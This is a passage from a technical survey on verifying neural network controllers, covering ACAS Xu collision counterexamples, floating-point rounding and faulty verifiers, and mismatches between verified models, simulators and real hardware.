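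The plant adds no error to this calculation. While the turn rate is fixed, the equations are linear in the positions and velocities of the two aircraft, so a star set can represent the earlier states exactly, with no wrapping effect. The set is enlarged only at the start, where straight edges must enclose a short arc of possible headings.

When the search finds a path to a collision, the program picks a starting state from it and simulates the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the counterexample is real for the original system. If they do not, the program halves one of the grid sizes and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a real collision or with a proof that the rounded system is safe. Such a proof does not apply to the original networks, which can give different advice between cell midpoints.

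The gap would close if engineers built the rounding into the aircraft's controller. Bak and Tran suggest this as a possible route to certification, though the controller would usually perform slightly worse.

### The collisions it found

The search for a full proof failed within a minute. Finding a collision that also occurred with the original networks usually took less time. The ideal assumptions make these counterexamples more convincing because they rule out a noisy sensor, a slow pilot or a hostile intruder as the cause.

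The most worrying case is a tail chase. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, while the ownship flies at 114 ft/s and is already moving away from the intruder's path. If both aircraft flew straight from the starting state that Bak and Tran list, they would pass more than 4,200 ft apart. But when they are about 54,500 ft apart, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning right until the ownship is back in the intruder's path. The aircraft come within 254 ft of each other.

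In another case, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier. By their own equations, though, a shorter turn begun at the same time would also have prevented the collision. An ownship that followed the first ten seconds of advice and then flew straight would have passed about 1,080 ft from the intruder.

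A third collision probably results from the way the networks receive angles. The intruder's direction is given as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, so when an intruder directly behind the ownship moves slightly sideways, the angle can jump from one end of the scale to the other. In this 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right when the angle jumps. The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s, so the collisions are not limited to very fast intruders.

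### A proof for fast aircraft only

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to 1,000–1,200 ft/s and left the intruder's speed unrestricted. They also used a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

The proof applies to the rounded system, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in 0.42 s, so they can enter and leave it between checks. The search covers every starting distance, so it also includes the same encounter shifted by half a second, which will often reveal the collision. This isn't guaranteed, because the shift also changes when the system gives its advice. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend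 the analysis to all times between checks.

For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system is unsafe, and refining the grid revealed a collision when the original networks are used as well. In that collision, the aircraft are closing a vertical gap and are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, only 1.5 ft inside the limit.

This case may also depend on an implementation error. The controller uses the network whose τ value is closest to the current one. Katz and colleagues give the sixth network's τ as 40 s, but Bak and Tran give 50 s, and the switching times in their recorded encounter match 50 s. If 40 s is correct, Bak and Tran's program used the wrong network for about ten seconds of this encounter, and the 1.5 ft result may not hold once the error is corrected. The same doubt applies to the half of the speed-limited proof in which τ changes. It does not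 affect the other three collisions, because the aircraft in those fly at the same altitude and τ is always zero.

### What simulation would have found

Developers originally tested the compressed networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters that were drawn from models of how aircraft really fly and included sensor noise. Such tests estimate risk, usually by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. As the tail chase shows, a system can lower the total and still cause new collisions.

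Bak and Tran checked whether random testing could have found the failures. They repeated the 1.5 million runs a hundred times for each vertical case, under their own ideal assumptions, with starting states chosen uniformly over the operating range.

| | Same altitude | Closing a vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per batch of 1.5 million, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
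| Fastest ownship in a collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With the aircraft at the same altitude, almost any batch would have shown that the system is unsafe. With a vertical gap, an average of 0.07 collisions per batch over a hundred batches means seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the batches had none. If collisions occur independently at this rate, a team that ran only one batch of 1.5 million would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

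The simulated collisions were also much alike. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the ownship flew at 133 ft/s on average and the intruder at 998 ft/s. (One sentence of the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft, but the averages are clear.) No intruder in these collisions flew slower than 928 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder at 390 ft/s. From the simulations alone, an engineer might have wrongly concluded that the system is safe when the ownship flies faster than 500 ft/s.

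These rates don't predict how often real aircraft would collide, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and headings.

### Narrower proofs and later work

Several groups had already proved closed-loop safety for easier versions of the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did so for HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system with smaller networks. Their analysis kept both aircraft at fixed speeds and took 227 processor hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on 128 processors, or at most about two processor hours. But Julian and Kochenderfer's method can also account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's backward search leaves out.

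*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks and noted that no proof of collision avoidance existed for all starting states. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) later proved that the five networks for equal altitude were safe in ten encounters, including two tail chases and a head-on approach. This is consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the speeds and headings in each encounter were fixed and only the ownship's starting position varied, within a strip of 10,000 by 400 ft. The controller also acted every two seconds instead of every second.

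Two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten cases. On average, nnenum took about three minutes per case and NNV about 39 hours. In one of the tail chases, the two tools' simulations placed the ownship up to about 1,100 ft apart. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest this may be because the tools use different equation solvers or model the plant slightly differently. Both proofs may be correct, but they don't seem to be about exactly the same closed loop.

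In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the closed-loop question into a series of benchmarks, from one uncertain quantity up to the full operating range. They considered the full range out of reach for the verification tools of the time. In a million random runs over that range at equal altitude, about 0.0008% ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04 to 0.06% when it held a constant turn, which is at least fifty times as high. Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder flies straight is therefore favourable in practice as well as in principle.

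No one appears to have since produced a safety proof that covers the full range, even for a repaired set of networks. Such a proof is impossible for the original 45 networks because the collisions do occur in the model. The open questions are where in the range these networks are safe and whether retraining can remove the failures.

None of this shows that aircraft in service are unsafe. According to Boniol and colleagues, the operational system relies on certified tables, and the networks are a proposed replacement. An early version of the 2022 paper was titled "Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe", and *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites it under that title. The final title limits the claim to a neural network compression of an early prototype.

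Recent work tries to save memory while keeping the table's exact advice. Boniol and colleagues store the advisories as binary decision diagrams, graphs that merge identical parts of the table and return the table's advisory for every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with a small table that holds only the entries the network gets wrong. In their tests on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system agreed with the full table at every grid point.

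Where the network agrees with the table, the compression has added no errors, but this does not prove that the table's own advice avoids collisions. Checking that still requires analysing the closed loop. Bak and Tran's search could in principle analyse the loop with a table too, because it only needs to look up the advice for each grid cell.

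## Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most of the proofs so far treat the network as an exact mathematical function and the verifier as free of errors. In practice, both run on computers that round numbers, and programmers make mistakes. The computation condition fails if the verifier is wrong about the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic. Even with a perfect verifier, rounding in the installed network can break the implementation condition.

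### Why the installed network differs from the ideal one

Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, while double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

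The order of the calculation also affects the result. Even in single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. Every neuron adds up a list of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. When a machine divides a sum among parallel units, the order can change between runs.

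Rounding can also destroy properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### A correct bound on the wrong network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the output that a given machine computes. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. A verifier can correctly prove that the exact sum is at least 1, but a machine that adds these numbers from left to right in single precision outputs 0.

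Outward rounding in the verifier does not close this gap. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value but may not contain the machine's output. If the verifier evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, the sum becomes the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2]. This contains both the exact value, 1, and the machine's output, 0. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1], which excludes the machine's output.

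Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the machine's output if the verifier adds in the same order as the machine and uses the same precision and rounding rules. If the machine may add in any order, then for some inputs and some orders used by the verifier, the interval misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. Zonotopes and linear relaxation have the same problem, because for a sum of known numbers they reduce to much the same interval calculation.

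They then tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, including MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. The test networks all recognised handwritten digits and were built, as an attacker could build them, to behave well on one machine and badly on another. One of them classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. No verifier reliably detected the networks that depended on precision. All eight succeeded on the easiest of three networks that depended on the order of addition, and failed on the hardest. Only DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono succeeded on the one in between.

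The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments where the researchers ran it, so this failure involves a possible order of addition that they did not observe. The precision failures are more serious in practice because the bad behaviour did occur. A controller is also an easier case than a large image network on a GPU, because it is small and often runs on a single processor. Engineers can therefore fix the order of every sum and make the verifier use the same order.

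### How large ordinary rounding errors are

Networks built to mislead a verifier give little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The certifier checks that a classification stays the same when the image changes by a distance of at most ε. It computes in exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified, so any false certificate would come from rounding in the network.

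In single precision, Murray found false certificates only for distances ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Researchers normally use distances of 0.141 to 0.3 for these classifiers, which are at least 70,000 times larger. A non-exhaustive search among ordinary images refuted no certificates at those distances, because the safety margins were much larger than the rounding errors. In half precision, a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 9 × 10⁻³, so a margin that is ample in one format may not be enough in a format with fewer bits.

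Murray also deliberately changed the weights of the handwriting network, which made its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The change was not apparent from the accuracy or the certificates, so engineers cannot assume that a network from someone they don't trust has small rounding errors.

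In the cruise control, single precision stores a distance of 100 m to within 0.004 mm. If rounding in the network pushed every command 0.001 m/s² too high for the full five seconds, the car would end up about 1.3 cm further forward, ignoring the engine's lag and the network's reaction to the changed gap. This shift matters only if the computed set of states comes within 1.3 cm of the unsafe set.

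Rounding matters more when a controller chooses between separate actions. If two advisories of an ACAS Xu network have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change the advisory from left to right and greatly alter the aircraft's path. A verifier can guard against this by treating both advisories as possible whenever their scores differ by less than the largest rounding error.

Stability proofs also have little margin for rounding error close to the equilibrium. Suppose the controller of the halving loop can output commands only in steps of 0.001. At x = 0.0008 the ideal command is −0.0004, which rounds to zero, so the state stops moving and V stops falling. Verifiers usually exclude a small region around the equilibrium, which avoids this problem if the region is wide enough.

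### When the verifier itself is wrong

DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) already allowed for rounding, but most research on verifiers hardly discussed it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) pointed out that the verifier and the network both compute with rounded numbers, while the proof assumes exact arithmetic. They refuted certificates by looking for images almost exactly at the edge of the certified range. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that made the mixed-integer solver inside a complete verifier give wrong results. Szász and colleagues repeated that test and got wrong results from MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on numerical optimisation. Verifiers that only propagate bounds were not affected.

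In the annual VNN-COMP contest, the organisers usually don't know in advance whether a property holds, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The table shows the wrong answers on the regular benchmarks, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
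| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The two columns for 2025 come from the same runs. The organisers noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they also scored the contest with a small tolerance. That raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounts for most of them, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" verdicts are unsound because the tool estimates the range of outputs from samples and numerical searches.

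A tolerance can also lead two tools to conflicting results that are both defensible. If a property holds by a very small margin, one tool can prove it while another finds a "counterexample" that exists only because of the tolerance. In 2026 the organisers therefore accepted a counterexample as a refutation of another tool's proof only if it violated the property exactly on a reference installation. Counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to 10⁻⁴ in the network's output still earned points.

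The totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate, a newcomer not in the table, had 955 wrong answers in 2026, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the part that prints counterexamples. Such a bug raises false alarms but never certifies an unsafe controller. Errors also occur outside large image networks. In 2026, nnenum gave one wrong answer on ACAS Xu and another on a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems.

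### Tests with known answers

If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of image transformers. No other tool could refute any of them, and the results turned out only later to be unsound. The contest's 100 networks built from logical formulas avoid this problem, because their designer knew in advance which formulas have a solution.

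In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built harder tests by hiding counterexamples in networks. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to classify everything around them correctly. They then ran strong automated searches and discarded every counterexample the searches found, which left 206 in 26 small networks. These inputs lie very close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, where a search easily misses them. A verifier that returns "safe" for one of these cases must contain an error.

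α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two top tools of the 2025 contest, both failed. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, each tool claimed in one of its settings to have proved all nine cases safe. The cause was not rounding. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks, and its developers suspect a fault in its connection to an external solver. PyRAT made no false claims on the networks it could handle.

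Agreement between verifiers can mislead. Two verifiers with different search methods returned the same false proof because both relied on faulty code in a shared library. A second verifier is a real check only where it does not share the first one's components. Tests such as SoundnessBench can reveal bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still have some.

### Allowing for rounding in the bounds

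Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. PyRAT offers it on ordinary processors, whereas Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. For a proof to cover the deployed network, the verifier must also allow for rounding in that network.

Allowing for rounding error can greatly reduce how much a verifier can prove. The verifier GPUPoly adds an allowance for every product in its analysis. On a network that classifies images of clothing, it verified correct and stable answers for 49% of the test images when it ignored single-precision rounding, but for only 0.02% when it accounted for rounding. Murray instead bounds the network's total rounding error once and subtracts that bound from the safety margin. This works without knowing the order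 of addition because, in any order, the error of a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values.

How much Murray's method lowers the share of certified images depends on the task. For handwritten digits, it fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. For colour photographs, it fell from 46% to 19%, though measuring the actual error with a double-precision copy of the network raised it to 33%. In double precision the allowance did not lower the share, and in half precision the method certified no images. A controller with a few thousand parameters can often use double precision, which may be the simplest remedy for ordinary rounding. The allowance is still necessary, since Murray found false certificates in double precision too, at distances below 10⁻¹⁴.

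In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Every number is stored as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions are exact as long as no result grows too large for the format. With 32-bit whole numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order. Only multiplications round, by at most one step, which gives the verifier a simple error bound. But engineers must choose a step fine enough for small values and prove that large ones never overflow.

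### Verifying the code itself

A software verifier can analyse the C program that runs in the vehicle, including its number formats and order of operations, so in principle it can settle the implementation condition directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 short programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest.

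Checking did not work reliably for more than one layer at a time, so even a small controller cannot yet be verified this way. Standard mathematical functions also cause difficulty because their exact outputs differ between libraries. Supplying explicit code for these functions improved the results only slightly.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Network verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs, so proving one correct is hardly feasible. Instead, a verifier can log its reasoning for a much smaller program to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recommend this because only the small checker then has to be trustworthy.

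A counterexample needs no log, since anyone can run the network on it. For a proof, the log is a tree. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes its structure: each branching point records a case split, and each end point contains a list of numbers that proves the case impossible. In the halving loop, for example, a verifier can prove x⁺ < 0.6 by splitting on the second ReLU unit. When that unit is off, a violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

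x − 0.5a₁ ≥ 0.6

a₁ − x ≥ 0

1 − x ≥ 0

Multiplying them by 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.5 ≥ 0.6, which is false, so no violation exists in this case. Another short list of multipliers covers the case where the unit is on. A solver may take a long time to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that logs for true-or-false formulas work the same way. Each step lists the earlier steps it depends on, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough to verify.

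Marabou writes such logs for networks. Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, which brings back some of the original doubt, but researchers have written another checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this was the first certified checker for network verification. The main drawback is the size of the log, which grows with the number of case splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons.

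VNN-COMP's organisers want to require proof logs in the long term. For a closed loop, the log would also have to prove that each enclosure contains the plant's motion, so the checker would need to handle proofs about differential equations. A proof log for the ideal network does not show that the implementation condition holds, because the checker confirms the verifier's reasoning, not the behaviour of the installed code.

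### Safety proofs with room for error

The remaining approach builds error tolerance into the safety proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) do this in differential dynamic logic, the logic used for the unlimited-time control envelopes. Their proofs allow for bounded errors in sensing, actuation and computation, so they hold for any implementation whose errors stay within those bounds.

The braking example shows how much such a tolerance adds to the required gap. A car that is closing at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and acts once a second can coast only if the gap is more than 20 m. Suppose rounding can make the actual acceleration up to 0.01 m/s² higher than the ideal command, which is already a generous allowance for single precision. The car then covers up to 10.005 m in the first second and needs 10.02 m to brake, so the required gap grows by about 2.5 cm. If the sensors can misjudge the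 gap by 0.1 m and the closing speed by 0.1 m/s, and the brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s², the required gap grows by 61 cm even with perfect arithmetic.

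## Errors in the model of the plant, its timing and its sensors

Even a flawless verifier only proves a statement about equations, and the real system may behave worse than those equations predict. Suppose the halving loop has an added disturbance, x⁺ = 0.5x + d, and starts at zero, and the engineer assumes that d never exceeds 0.1 in size. Whenever |x| ≤ 0.2, the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 in size, so the state stays within 0.2 forever. This proof is correct for the assumed disturbance, but if the real disturbance is a steady 0.3, the state moves to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and approaches 0.6.

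The loop consists of a plant, x⁺ = x + u + d, and a controller that commands u = −0.5x. Any part of the loop can differ from its description. In the table, the disturbance d stays within 0.1 except in the second row.

| Real system | Next state | Size the state can approach |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.5x + d | 0.2 |
| Disturbance of up to 0.3 | 0.5x + d | 0.6 |
| Actuator delivers 80% of each command | 0.6x + d | 0.25 |
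| Sensor is wrong by an error e of up to 0.1 | 0.5x − 0.5e + d | 0.3 |
| Command takes effect one step late | x − 0.5 × (previous x) + d | 0.33 |

In the last row, where the command is late, a single disturbance of size 1 changes the following states by 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. The sizes of these changes add up to 10/3, so disturbances of 0.1 with the worst possible signs can push the state towards 0.33. If states beyond 0.24 are unsafe, the certificate for the modelled loop is optimistic in all four other cases.

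### When the controller acts

In the 2026 closed-loop competition, a difference in assumed timing was enough to change a verdict. A pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) from upright and may be moving further away at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller must bring the angle below 1 radian within half a second, then keep it between 0 and 1 radian for another half second. Three tools proved that it does this under sample-and-hold, where the controller takes a reading every 0.05 s and holds its output constant in between. The tool immrax instead models the network as acting continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that, with continuous control, a simulated run from the largest starting angle and speed has not entered the allowed range after half a second.

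Here only the delayed controller meets the requirement, although engineers usually expect delay to do harm. A likely reason is that the pendulum is swinging back towards upright, so each held command responds to an angle slightly larger than the current one and therefore pushes slightly harder. The margin must be small, since a held command is on average only 0.025 s old. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops, but only the verdict for the loop with the device's actual timing applies to the device.

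The competition report names attitude control as another problem where immrax's assumption changed the outcome. However, its results table lists immrax's verdict as "falsified", while according to the text immrax verified the property, as the other three tools did. Because of this contradiction, the pendulum is the only clear example for now.

Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps is another assumption about time, and in the CLIPPER study it made three proved properties false. A fixed control period is also an assumption. If a busy processor delays the next reading to 0.06 s, a proof for a period of exactly 0.05 s does not cover that run.

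### One pilot out of many

The loop in the competition's VerticalCAS problem includes a pilot, who gets new advice every second and whose response nobody can predict exactly. The pilot's aircraft is 129 to 133 ft above an intruder and descending towards it. The property requires a vertical gap of more than 100 ft after each of the first ten seconds, for any response the advice allows. After "climb" or "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 ft/s².

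Some tools can't handle all these choices efficiently, so the organisers allow them to fix one strategy. The pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both strategies, while JuliaReach analysed only the middle one. If the aircraft is initially descending at 19.5 ft/s, the property holds under both strategies, and at 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s it fails under both. At 22.5 ft/s, the tools verified the property for the middle acceleration and falsified it for the worst one.

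The benchmark's equations show how close this case is. The table starts from the smallest allowed gap, 129 ft, and assumes the network calls for upward acceleration from the first second. The last column is for a pilot whose acceleration falls between two of the listed values.

| Time | Gap at 9.39 ft/s² (middle) | Gap at 8.05 ft/s² (worst) | Gap at 8.6 ft/s² (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft | 110.8 ft |
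| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft | 101.2 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft | 100.2 ft |
| Smallest gap at any time | 102.0 ft | 97.6 ft | 99.6 ft |

The same calculation for the other starting speeds reproduces all eight verdicts, which suggests that the assumption about the network's advice is right.

A pilot who makes ten decisions with three options each can act in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and a fixed strategy covers one of them for each starting state. Even the "worst" strategy may not be the worst overall, because each choice is based on looking only one second ahead. A different choice could change the network's later advice and lead to a worse result. A proof under a fixed strategy therefore doesn't establish the property for all allowed pilots, although a violation disproves it, because the pilot following that strategy is one of them. The property covering all allowed pilots is false at 22.5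 ft/s and above, and still unproved at 19.5 ft/s.

A set-based verifier could treat the pilot's acceleration as a disturbance that may take any value between 8.05 and 10.73 ft/s² at each step. One proof would then cover every sequence of accelerations in that range, though the computed sets would be larger and the verifier might return "unknown".

The last column of the table also shows that a verifier can miss a violation if it checks only at the sampling instants. The gap is above 100 ft after two seconds and after three, but it falls to 99.6 ft in between, and the benchmark would count this run as safe.

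Neither verdict is strong evidence for or against a real near collision, because the aircraft lose horizontal separation only 25 s after the start. A small vertical gap in the third second is not yet dangerous, and the check ends 15 s before the aircraft meet. The written benchmark also gives the advised climb and descent rates in the wrong unit, as 1,500 and 2,500 ft/s instead of ft/min. In a program that copied this error, a pilot climbing at 1,500 ft/min would never count as complying and would keep accelerating. The error would not affect the violation at 22.5 ft/s, because the aircraft is still descending when it happens.

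### A proved model and a simulator that disagree

A proof that covers every driver needs a model in which the drivers are free to act. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, built such a model for a public case study in which a network drives a car on a highway. They used differential dynamic logic, as in the earlier proofs for unlimited time. In the model, the controlled car shares a lane with one other car, which may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car may read its sensors at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. Its brakes may deliver less than full power, but never less than a guaranteed minimum.

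When the controlled car is behind, the envelope follows the same rule as in the earlier braking example, except that the car ahead may now brake as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the controlled car is guaranteed to brake at only 5 m/s². The car ahead stops in 56 m and the controlled car in 90 m, so the controlled car needs about 34 m of free space even if it is already braking. If it may wait one second before braking, it needs 64 m. Assuming that its brakes always deliver 8 m/s² would cut that to 30 m, less than half the distance.

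KeYmaera X checked the proof for the car behind in about 15 seconds. Prebet and colleagues then wanted to verify the networks supplied with the case study, which its organisers had trained in the highway-env simulator. They found that the simulator models the cars differently from the case study's written specification.

In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed to match the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. No proof about the specified action could cover networks trained with this configuration, so Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network.

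Other differences between the simulator and the proved model remained. The simulator always gives the car full braking power. The surrounding cars follow a model originally meant for studying traffic congestion and almost never brake hard. The simulator's runs also appear to start in only a small part of the states that the specification allows. A check of whether the simulated traffic moves as the proved model predicts would have failed in most of the state space.

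The new network had two layers of 256 neurons. Prebet and colleagues saw no crashes in 1,000 random simulated runs with the default traffic. But when the car ahead made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking power, 996 of 1,000 runs ended in a crash, although every run began in a state where braking in time would have prevented one.

They also searched for every state in which the network leaves the envelope. The search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions. Even in the default traffic, where the random runs had produced no crashes, simulations started from one point in each region produced 538, all of which braking would have prevented.

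Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network under harsher conditions. Most runs started in states where a crash was still avoidable, and at every control step a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also simplified the problem by fixing braking power at 5 m/s².

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 layers of 256 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Cars in the verified property | 2 | 2 to 5 |
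| Crashes in 1,000 random runs, car ahead braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Regions with unsafe actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes started from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes started from these regions, car ahead braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network's crash counts show that a thousand random runs without a crash missed thousands of unsafe situations. The counts are higher than the first network's, but the second network is not necessarily worse, because its property covers more cars and the two sets of starting points come from different regions. In random tests with the first network, a runtime monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking prevented all crashes.

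Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 of the runs in default traffic and 40 of those with hard braking, the car crashed even if it braked at once. This happened because the simulator used Euler's rule, which moves a car at its old speed for a whole time step before updating the speed. With ten steps per second, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 91.5 m instead of the correct 90 m. With a hundred steps per second, it stops after 90.15 m. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the car that braked at once no longer crashed, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

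In this study the proved model allowed more behaviour than the simulator, which is why verification found dangers that training had hidden. If Prebet and colleagues had written the simulator's full braking power and considerate traffic into the model, the proof would not have covered some of these dangers, and a network could have received an optimistic certificate. They always treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong because the case study has a written specification, but they note that in other projects the model may be wrong. Nobody compared either with a real car, so the study measures how much the model and simulator differ from each other, not how accurately they describe real driving.

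### Laser measurements in a real hallway

The racing car experiment, published in 2020, does include hardware. Ivanov and colleagues had to model both the car and what its laser range finder would measure in every position. Their model of the car's motion has four state variables (two for position, one each for speed and heading). It ignores sideways slip, which is small at the car's top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and they found that this hardly affected the model's predictions.

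The measurements were much harder to handle. For each laser ray, the model has to determine which wall the ray hits and then calculate the distance. When the computed set of positions and headings is large enough for a ray to hit either of two walls, the verifier must follow both cases. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also difficult, because a small change in heading causes a large change in distance. If a wall is 0.75 m to the side, a ray travels 4.3 m before hitting it at an angle of 10 degrees and 4.8 m at 9 degrees, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading becomes half a metre of uncertainty in the network's input.

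A full scan has 1,081 rays. Most of the networks used 21, and the largest set-up the verifier could handle had 41. With 41 rays, the verifier did not finish two of the 100 pieces of the starting strip within 24 hours, and with 61 it produced no proof in the time allowed. Only about 10% of the computing time went into the network, and the rest into the car and its measurements.

Across all twelve networks, the car drove safely in 109 of 120 runs (about 90%) with most reflective surfaces covered, and in 76 of 120 in the unmodified hallway. Losing several rays to reflections near a corner can make a wall look like an opening. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes that occurred with the surfaces covered to faults that remained.

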